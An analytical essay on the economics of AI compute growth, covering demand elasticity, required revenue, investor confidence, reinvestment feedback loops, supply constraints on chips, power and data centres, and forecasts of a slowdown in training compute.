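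The second reason is that firms substitute AI for other things, such as human labour, when AI becomes cheaper. Economists measure how readily they do this with the elasticity of substitution. A fall in the price of AI raises its share of total spending if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1. While AI is a small part of the economy, halving its price raises its share by about 41% if the elasticity is 1.5 and lowers it by about 29% if the elasticity is 0.5.

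Epoch AI's main evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds each year. This refutes the claim that efficiency always reduces spending, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase. Spending might have risen as much or more with worse algorithms, because AI was also gaining new abilities and attracting new investors.

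Many people call the effect a Jevons paradox, after the observation that using a resource more efficiently can raise its total consumption. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) applied the term to AI that April, when unit costs were falling, total spending was rising and the industry still couldn't meet demand. But elasticity is hard to measure during a shortage, because developers use any efficiency gain to serve waiting customers and keep buying chips, whether or not they would do so once the shortage ended. Epoch AI itself warns against relying on the paradox, since most studies of energy find that efficiency reduces consumption overall.

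As computation became cheaper, spending on computers first rose and then fell as a share of the US economy. The real cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of US GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then fell after the dot-com crash to about 0.6% by the time of Epoch AI's article. Saturation is a plausible reason for the decline, since few people want a second phone, however cheap it is.

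AI would follow the same path if most people wanted only a good chatbot. Once they all had one, halving the compute it needs would halve the bill. Epoch AI expects AI to avoid this because it could replace workers. US wages amount to about 60% of GDP, a hundred times the share spent on computing hardware, so spending could rise a long way before reaching that limit. The argument depends on what AI will be able to do in the future, so past spending can't confirm it.

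### Agents that use more tokens when tokens are cheap

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, propose a more specific mechanism. When tokens become cheaper, firms serve more customers and also redesign their software to use more tokens per task, by having it check its own work, call other tools and reason for longer. Zhang and Zhang call this a structural Jevons paradox.

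A price cut raises total spending on tokens only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1. In the model, this elasticity has two parts:

elasticity of token use = scale effect + (response of complexity to price × response of token use to complexity)

The scale effect covers the extra tasks that firms do because tokens are cheaper. Suppose its elasticity is 0.6, and making software 1% more complex raises its token use by 0.8%. If firms don't redesign their software, halving the price increases token use by 52% and lowers spending by 24%. Now suppose firms also make their software 0.8% more complex for every 1% fall in price. The total elasticity is then 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.24, and halving the price raises spending by 18%. With the other numbers fixed, a price cut raises spending, as the paradox requires, only if the complexity response exceeds (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5.

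Zhang and Zhang describe the conditions for the paradox as general, but their proposition assumes that the complexity response is large enough to produce it. Their simulation takes its parameters from scaling laws, rough industry figures and the model's own theory, not from measurements of how buyers reacted to price cuts. The paper shows how spending could rise but doesn't establish whether the complexity response is that large.

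The equations also imply a limit that the paper doesn't emphasize. Because extra complexity brings diminishing benefits, if token prices keep falling and customers pay the same for the finished service, a firm eventually raises complexity just enough to keep its token cost per unit of service constant. Redesign alone then brings the elasticity to 1 but no higher, and total token spending grows only as fast as sales of the service, however elaborate the agents. If competition also pushed down the price of the service, token spending could fall.

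Recent data show that efficiency gains haven't reduced purchases of compute so far. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6×, so each unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much agent work. If demand for agents had been fixed, their operators could have cut the compute they used by over 40%, but total computing capacity grew instead. This is stronger evidence that demand grew than of how elastic it is, because coding agents also improved a lot that year.

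### How much AI would have to earn

*The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth* (Martens, 2024), written for the think tank Bruegel, argues that costs are outrunning benefits. Martens supposes that technology firms, which make up a tenth of the economy, invest $1 trillion in AI and that this raises productivity in the rest of the economy by 3%, and so total output by 2.7%. If the technology firms captured half of that gain, the economy would have to be larger than $70 trillion for them to recover their investment. That is about the size of all the advanced economies together. He calls $1 trillion a credible choke point, and his extrapolation of AI investment reaches 160% of world GDP by 2035, which is impossible.

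If the estimate for 2027 is right, capex will pass $1 trillion that year, so the test is no longer hypothetical. But it is stricter than necessary because it compares the whole investment with a single year's gain, while a 3% rise in productivity lasts and the equipment works for several years. If technology firms captured half of such a gain across the advanced economies, they would earn about $1 trillion every year and could keep investing at that level indefinitely. The stronger part of Martens's case is that they couldn't keep increasing investment without further gains.

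Wachter and Wachter start from the investment and work out what would justify it. They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, so the 2022 level of capex, $155 billion, would maintain a stock of $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027, the five companies will have invested about $2,450 billion if the forecasts hold. In the model, a profit-maximizing firm's stock of capital is proportional to its productivity, and the productivity of the AI sector has to rise by a factor of

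(2,450/620 + 0.75)/1.75 ≈ 2.7

The 0.75 is the part of the old stock that survives the first year, and the 1.75 is the new stock plus three years of replacement. The factor ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, which was also the first of the companies to have capex exceed its cash flow.

In the model, each $100 of AI equipment must earn about $40 a year, with $25 to replace worn-out equipment and $15 for the return investors require. A stock of equipment 2.7 times as large as before the boom would have to earn about $420 billion a year more. You and Bye cite an estimate of about $175 billion a year for the revenue of the whole generative AI industry in June 2026. Not all of that reaches the owners of the equipment, but the figure also leaves out what AI adds to earnings from advertising and other products. Two more years of growth at the 2025 rate would easily close the gap between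 current revenue and the required earnings, but a return to the growth rates of mature technology companies would not.

Wachter and Wachter stress that their method measures what managers believe, which may be wrong. In a race where the winner takes most of the market, each company may also invest as if it will win, and their total investment will then exceed what the market can repay. Martens made a similar point about companies that are afraid to be the first to cut back. In Zhang and Zhang's model, with four rival developers and technology that advances 10% a year, a developer that stops investing loses nearly 30% of the value of its AI models each year through obsolescence alone. Spending to avoid such losses can sustain compute growth for a while even if the industry's profits don't rise.

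Even a real 2.7-fold productivity gain would not sustain capex growth. Once the companies have built the equipment that the gain justifies, they only need to replace it. Wachter and Wachter give a 25% chance to a scenario with no further breakthroughs by 2030, in which investment settles at about $440 billion a year, less than half the 2027 estimate. Continued growth requires a series of new gains, consistent with the earlier result that a feedback loop with a strength below 1 needs growth from outside.

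### Valuations that depend on belief

Several economists doubt that "bubble or not" is the right question. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, describes a model in which high share prices can be justified and still collapse. Investment depends on q, the market value of capital divided by the cost of replacing it:

growth of capital = ψ ln(q) − δ

where δ is the yearly rate of depreciation and ψ measures how strongly firms respond to high valuations. With illustrative values of δ = 10% and ψ = 0.5, capital grows about 10% a year when q is 1.5. It stays constant when q is 1.22 and shrinks by 10% a year when q is 1.

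High valuations thus finance the build-up of AI capital. In the model, they can later prove correct for two reasons. AI does the work of people, so additional capital keeps earning a good return for longer than usual. AI also shifts income from workers to owners of capital, who save more of it, and the extra saving eventually lowers interest rates, which justifies high valuations.

The model has two stable outcomes, one with little AI capital and one with a great deal. The economy can move from the low-capital outcome to the high-capital one only if investors remain confident throughout the transition. If they lose confidence halfway, q falls, firms stop investing, and the economy weakens, which confirms the pessimism even though the technology hasn't changed. If AI is productive enough, the low-capital outcome disappears and confidence matters much less. The high-capital outcome may disappear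 instead if AI is less productive than expected, borrowing becomes more expensive, or equipment becomes obsolete faster.

The obsolescence condition complicates the feedback view, because better chips directly increase computation per dollar but also reduce the value of the chips investors have already paid for. Caballero calls his result a possibility argument and doesn't claim that current valuations fit it. The model also treats the whole economy as one investor, so it can't explain why investors favour one developer over another, as they seem to do. Axios reported in April 2026 that heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for OpenAI's shares, while Anthropic benefited from a reputation for discipline.

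### Telling a self-financing loop from a speculative one

Fast growth in both revenue and compute is consistent with either account, since a speculative boom also produces revenue while it lasts. The revenue that new compute brings in is better evidence. If a developer doubles its compute and its revenue also doubles, the new capacity earns about as much as the old. If revenue rises by only 30%, investors are covering the rest of the cost, even if total revenue is large. The comparison should allow about a year for new capacity to come into use.

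When a start-up buys tokens with venture capital, the developer records revenue, but the money still comes from investors who expect future returns. Revenue from profitable companies that renew their contracts at full price is much better evidence that AI's earnings can sustain spending on compute. Public figures don't yet separate these two kinds of revenue.

Loan terms give an earlier signal than company accounts of whether AI revenue can sustain spending on compute. If lenders came to trust that revenue, the share of debt without a supplier's guarantee would rise from the 13% in Anthropic's chip deal, and the extra interest on unguaranteed debt would shrink. If suppliers had to guarantee more debt to keep sales growing, that would suggest they were financing their own customers, as telecommunications equipment makers did in the late 1990s.

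The best test of whether revenue or investors' expectations sustain the growth in compute would be a fall in AI companies' share prices while customers kept buying. Developers that funded their growth from revenue could keep adding compute at about the rate their revenue allowed. If developers cut their orders sharply while revenue was still growing, that would show that the growth had depended on investors' expectations. Anthropic could probably have kept paying for its existing compute in the third quarter of 2026 without new capital, but it could hardly have paid for another fourfold increase.

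## Growth models, supply limits and forecasts of a slowdown

A developer can keep quadrupling its compute only if its new chips bring in enough revenue to pay for the next ones and suppliers can make, house and power them. Economists have recently included revenue in growth models of AI, but they have very little data on how strongly revenue responds to better AI. Supply depends on how quickly companies can add factories, power plants and data centres, most of which take years to build.

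### Revenue inside the model

Tom Cunningham of METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, and eight co-authors set out the loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Better AI raises revenue, revenue pays for training compute, and training compute makes AI better. Let y be the percentage rise in revenue caused by a 1% rise in capability, and t the percentage rise in capability caused by a 1% rise in training compute. If the developer buys new compute in proportion to its revenue, 1% more training compute raises the yearly additions to compute by y × t per cent. The loop strength is therefore y × t, just as it was b × e for cumulative production, and the loop accelerates by itself if

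y × t > 1

Below 1, growth again fades unless outside causes sustain it.

Revenue can also pay for training data and for the compute that researchers use to improve algorithms. In addition, better AI can help to find better algorithms without any new chips, which is a software loop. The paper adds up all these effects. Progress accelerates by itself if

software loop + y(t + d) + ay(x + n)/(1 − f) > 1

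Here a measures how strongly capability responds to better algorithms, and f measures how strongly new algorithmic progress responds to past progress. The economic part of the condition depends on five elasticities that aren't part of the software loop.

| Elasticity | Effect of a 1% rise in | On | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | capability | output or revenue | Revenue is known, but not how much of it capability caused |
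| t | training compute | capability | About 6.5 on one scale |
| d | data | capability | Almost none |
| x | compute for experiments | progress in algorithms | Inconclusive |
| n | compute for running AI researchers | progress in algorithms | Almost none |

The value of t is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points on this index, so the loop through training compute would sustain itself if each extra point raised revenue by about 17%.

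The available data leave the loop strength uncertain, as a rough calculation shows. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to about $45 billion in May 2026. If better models had caused all of this increase, each point would have raised revenue by about 27%, and the loop strength would be about 1.5. If revenue had only tripled each year, which is more typical of frontier developers, each point would have raised it by about 10%, and the loop strength would be about 0.6. Both estimates are probably too high, because customers also need time to find uses for AI, and Anthropic may have taken some of its revenue from competitors.

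In the economy as a whole, y appears to be much smaller. The paper cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

Cunningham and his co-authors leave the economic loop out when they calibrate their model, both for simplicity and because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. They test only the software loop, which would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by 15%. Their rough estimate for recent models is 9%. Their finding that AI progress doesn't yet sustain itself therefore leaves open the possibility that revenue pays for ever more compute. The assumption that the economic loop is slow also makes more sense for the whole economy than for a company whose revenue triples every year.

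### Several loops at once

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a general condition for technologies that help to improve one another. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns to research. The test uses a matrix showing how much 1% more of each input, such as algorithms or compute, raises the rate at which every input accumulates. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, exceeds 1.

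With two inputs, the condition is easy to check by hand. Suppose 1% better algorithms speed up further progress in algorithms by 0.6% and additions to compute by 0.5%, while 1% more compute speeds up both by 0.5%. On its own, the algorithm loop falls short of 1 by 0.4 and the compute loop by 0.5. Together they accelerate if the product of these shortfalls is less than the product of the two cross-effects (algorithms on compute and compute on algorithms). They do in this example, because 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 is less than 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If both cross-effects were 0.4, their product would be 0.16 and growth would slow.

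An economic loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still matter a great deal. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. As with the simpler loop equation, an infinite result means that some assumption has to fail before then. The result also depends on AI doing all software research, which it didn't do in 2026.

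Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are judgements rather than measurements, and they draw on mathematical work by two of Davidson's co-authors, so they aren't independent support for the model. Chip production, the loop with the best odds, also depends on factories that take years to build.

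### An illustration of reinvestment

Invented numbers make it easier to see how much a loop with a strength below 1 depends on outside causes. Suppose a developer spends a fixed share of its revenue on compute, and its revenue rises by 0.5% for every 1% more compute it has. Chips provide 30% more computation per dollar each year, or 0.262 in log terms. Other causes, such as customers learning to use AI, add 0.4 to the yearly log growth of revenue. If G is the steady log growth of compute, then

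G = 0.4 + 0.5G + 0.262, which gives G = 0.662/0.5 = 1.32

Compute then grows about 3.8× a year and revenue about 2.9×. The feedback loop has a strength of 0.5, so by the amplification formula it doubles the growth that outside causes and better chips would produce on their own.

| Loop strength | Other growth in revenue (log) | Yearly chip improvement | Long-run growth of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
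| 0.5 | 0.4 | 30% | 3.8× |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 30% | 2.5× |
| 0.5 | 0 | 30% | 1.7× |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | none | 2.2× |
| 0.5 | 0 | none | fades towards 1× |
| 0.8 | 0 | 30% | 3.7× |

As with production, compute growth would slow only gradually if the other causes of revenue growth suddenly stopped. After one year, compute would still be growing about 2.7× a year, and after three years, 2.1× a year.

A loop strength of 0.8 with no other revenue growth gives almost the same revenue growth, about 2.9× a year, as a strength of 0.5 with substantial growth from other causes. No one could tell from a developer's accounts which case applied. But if chips stopped improving, compute growth would gradually fade in the stronger loop, while compute would keep growing 2.2× a year in the weaker one because other causes would still raise revenue.

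### How much of the world's compute is left to take

The illustration assumes that suppliers can deliver every chip the developer can pay for. One or two companies can grow faster than the whole industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, of which about 16 million were running if chips take three months to install.

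Many of the rest belonged to Google and Meta, which owned about a third of the world total. Epoch guesses that their frontier AI groups used roughly half of that, and that the other half went to uses like advertising, video recommendations and Google's cloud customers. Together, the five largest frontier developers (these four and xAI) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

World AI compute capacity tripled in 2025. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) finds a similar rate for the United States, where raw compute capacity grew over 200% a year in 2024 and 2025 and spending on AI compute grew over 140%. At these minimum rates, capacity tripled each year and spending rose 2.4-fold, so each dollar bought about 25% more computation than the year before. Spending therefore explains about four-fifths of the growth in capacity on a log scale. These figures cover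 all AI compute in the country rather than individual training runs.

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own compute every year while the world total triples. Their share then rises by a third each year, doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. If the world total grew only 2.5× a year, which is within the range Epoch considers likely, the two companies would reach 80% in about three years. If they started with 15% and the world total kept tripling, they would need almost six.

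Developers can take over existing capacity quickly if its owner is willing to rent it. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre and all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. Other owners may be less willing, and long-term contracts tie up much of the world's compute, so expansion would probably become harder and more expensive for the two companies well before their share reached 80%.

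Once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, they can quadruple theirs each year only if the world total also quadruples. Capital expenditure would then have to grow about 3.1× a year if chips improve 30% a year, or 2.7× if they keep improving at the recent rate of 49%. Epoch AI suggests it might start from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of world output. At these growth rates, it would reach 7–10% of world output in 2029 and 19–29% in 2030. This is possible only if AI makes the economy grow much faster, as the macroeconomic version of the loop requires.

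A slowdown after that point would be gradual. If capital expenditure stopped rising after a year in which capacity tripled, capacity would still grow about 1.9-fold the next year and 1.6-fold the year after, because each year's purchases would be large compared with the existing stock.

### Chips, memory, power and construction

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates how long each kind of expansion takes.

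| What has to expand | Usual time | What extra money can do |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chip factories | about 2 years | Add equipment, which takes 12–18 months to arrive |
| New advanced chip factories | 4–5 years | Very little in the short run |
| Large power plants | 2–3 years, historically up to 6 | Reopen retired plants |
| Data centres | 1–2 years, or up to 3 for the largest | Shorten some projects to a few months |

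Chip production is the slowest to expand. TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, produced between 1 and 2 million H100s in 2024. Epoch estimates that a single developer would have to pay for upgrades to existing factories once its investment in compute reached about $30 billion, and for new factories at about $300 billion. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 was $50 billion, which is above the first threshold. Money invested today can add many chips in 2028, but it can add very few in 2026 unless AI developers outbid other customers for factory capacity.

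Memory may be even scarcer. Its share of the component cost of AI chips rose between early 2024 and May 2026. If the other components still cost the same, the memory in each chip became 57% more expensive. Memory could have been in short supply, or newer chips could just use more of it. Memory factories are also expensive, so expanding supply probably takes about as long as it does for processors. After the glut of the mid-1980s, manufacturers have good reason to be careful about expanding.

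Power use grows only somewhat more slowly than compute. OpenAI forecast that its capacity would rise from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to a "low double-digit" figure in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its capacity would be growing about 2.5× a year. Another year at that rate would add 18 gigawatts for one company, equal to eighteen large one-gigawatt power plants. Developers would have to order most of those plants two or three years earlier, before they knew whether there would be revenue to pay for them.

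Of the supply limits, data centre construction is the one that more spending can ease most. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, although projects of that size usually take one to two years. That phase needed about 300 megawatts, and larger sites are harder to rush. Meta expects to finish its Hyperion site of more than 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030, which would mean four to five years of work. By opening a large site one building at a time, builders can put part of it into use long before the whole is finished.

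Local opposition can stop even a fully funded data centre project. *The Economist*, as cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, counted at least 20 American projects cancelled after such opposition in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. This isn't large compared with the $757 billion that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle invested between 2023 and 2025, and developers may have moved some of the cancelled projects elsewhere. Laboratories also paused some training in 2026 for safety reasons. In August, Axios reported a two-week pause at OpenAI.

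Enough money can eventually raise all of these limits, but they prevent compute from following revenue from one quarter to the next. Anthropic's revenue run rate more than tripled in the first three months of 2026, and no chip factory can triple its output in that time.

### What the rise in rental prices shows

Rental prices for graphics processors rose roughly 30% in early 2026. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause, because both were signing large contracts for more capacity. A chip normally becomes cheaper to rent as better ones appear, so the increase is good evidence that demand was growing faster than supply, even though supply was growing about threefold a year.

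The rental price also helps to show what was limiting growth at the time. Developers were competing for too few chips. If they had been short of money, they would have ordered less and prices would have fallen. The price doesn't show whether the shortage was in processors, memory, power or finished buildings, since any of these would make a working chip more expensive to rent. It may also exaggerate the shortage, because much of the world's compute is under long-term contract and a modest rise in demand can sharply raise the price of the rest.

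If prices kept rising, the loop would slow. In the reinvestment illustration, if computation became 30% more expensive every year, instead of each dollar buying 30% more, compute would grow only 1.3× a year instead of 3.8×. But high prices also make new factories and data centres more profitable. If investment can expand supply, rental prices should start falling within about two years, when equipment ordered in 2026 comes into use. If prices stayed high for much longer while the industry kept investing, supply limits would be harder to overcome than the usual building times suggest.

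### How longer waits slow growth

The lead times in Epoch's table increase with the size of the investment. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but an order large enough to require a new chip factory takes four to five years. Epoch estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, though it uses eight months elsewhere in the same article.

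At 4× a year, training compute grows tenfold in about 1.7 years. If each tenfold increase took a year longer, or about 2.7 years, growth would fall to 2.4× a year. Epoch applies this idea to the value of OpenAI's compute, which it estimated at over $15 billion in 2025 and growing about 2.2× a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch expects one around 2035. One extra year per tenfold increase would delay the cluster by only about two years, but the delays accumulate in Epoch's calculation.

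The argument depends on investors waiting for the results of one expansion before they pay for the next. Waiting is reasonable when nobody knows what a much larger system will earn. Some economic models leave out this uncertainty and produce extreme results. In one of them, GATE, the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. Actual investors proceed in stages, as Anthropic's lenders did. But if investors are confident enough to order the next expansion before the previous one is running, long lead times delay growth much less.

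The predicted slowdown in spending has not yet arrived. Epoch's article predicted that compute growth would slow soon, but OpenAI planned to spend three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025, which is faster than the 2.2× annual growth at the start of Epoch's forecast. This is only one company and one year, and much of the capacity for 2026 was probably ordered before the longest lead times began to matter. Still, the plan counts against the idea that uncertain returns would have made investors cautious by now.

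### Forecasts with and without a budget

A forecast that extends the trend needs only the date as input, and it predicts that the largest training run of 2030 will use about 3,000 times as much compute as the largest of 2025. Few forecasters seem willing to extend the trend very far. Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* deliberately extends straight lines into the future, yet its speaker expects growth in compute to fall below 5× a year within about two years and thinks it may already have done so.

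*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, replaces the line with a company's budget. It forecasts METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that AI completes with a given reliability. In the model, this depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. If training and experiments grow at the same rate, then

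growth of time horizon = constant × growth of compute

with both growth rates in log terms. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. If the horizon had been doubling every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, it would now double every fourteen.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker then use OpenAI's own 2025 forecast of its spending, in which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In their projection, AI that can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because AI reaches this harder milestone later, after more years of slower growth. Since the forecast uses data only up to 2025, the delays are more informative than the dates.

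The formula has some experimental support from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which developers used nearly the same algorithms for models of very different sizes. Within these families, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently developers had used the compute. But the gains levelled off a little for the largest models. The test also holds algorithms fixed, so it can't be used to check the assumption that algorithms improve more slowly when compute growth slows, which matters just as much for the forecast. The historical trend can't be used to check it either, because compute and time horizons both grew at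 steady rates before 2025.

The spending forecast is also an input. If AI turned out to be more useful than OpenAI expected in 2025, OpenAI's revenue would rise faster and it could buy more compute. The model doesn't include this effect, or the opposite case in which disappointing AI models reduce revenue and slow compute growth further. It replaces a trend in compute with a company's spending plan, which an account based on economic feedback would also have to explain.

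The table compares the growth of a developer's compute under several assumptions. The figures for reinvestment and longer waits come from the illustrative calculations above.

| Assumption | Growth a year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5× trend continues | 5× | 25× | 3,125× |
| Reinvestment with strong outside growth | 3.8× | 14× | 750× |
| Each tenfold increase takes an extra year | 2.4× | 5.7× | 76× |
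| Budgets stay flat and chips improve 30% a year | 1.3× | 1.7× | 3.7× |

After two years, the 5× trend and the reinvestment example differ by less than a factor of two. Even good outside estimates of a model's training compute can be wrong by a factor of three, so one new model couldn't show which forecast was better. A slowdown to 2.4× a year would be visible within two years if developers published enough about their largest runs, but they have rarely done so since early 2025.

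### Whether software could make up for fewer chips

Forecasters disagree even more about what a compute slowdown would do to AI progress, because they disagree about how much AI can speed up its own software research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that experiment compute limits algorithmic progress, so AI researchers can't speed it up without more compute. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, automated software research causes most of the acceleration. If the simulation is right, developers could keep improving AI quickly after chip supply slowed, and better AI might then earn enough to pay for new chip factories.

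There is some evidence that algorithms can't replace compute so easily. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms had improved about 2.5× a year for frontier-scale models but only 1.5× a year for small ones. In the most extreme version of this idea, better algorithms stop helping once they outrun the available compute. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because developers were paying for large models. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have much more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs.

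METR's test of AI agents gives another reason for doubt. The agents had to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements early on, but their gains almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while people kept finding improvements. The test covered only one task, and AI was improving quickly, so the result is weaker evidence about 2030 than about 2026.

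### How long developers could stay on trend

Training runs could follow the 5× trend for several years after growth in total compute slowed, because developers could devote a larger share of their chips to them. In 2025, Epoch AI expected this shift to sustain the trend for one or two more years. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have completed a run of about 12 times Grok 4's compute in a hundred days. If the company also tripled its share of the world's compute, the upper limit would be about 36 times Grok 4's compute. The 5× trend already required about twice Grok 4's compute by the end of 2025, which leaves room for about 18-fold growth from these two sources.

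If world capacity grows 2.5× a year while training runs grow 5×, the margin between them halves every year. A margin of 18 would last a little over four years, until early 2030. In practice it would run out sooner, because OpenAI also needs chips for experiments and to serve the customers whose payments finance the next run. After that, training compute could grow 5× a year only if the world's supply of AI compute did too.
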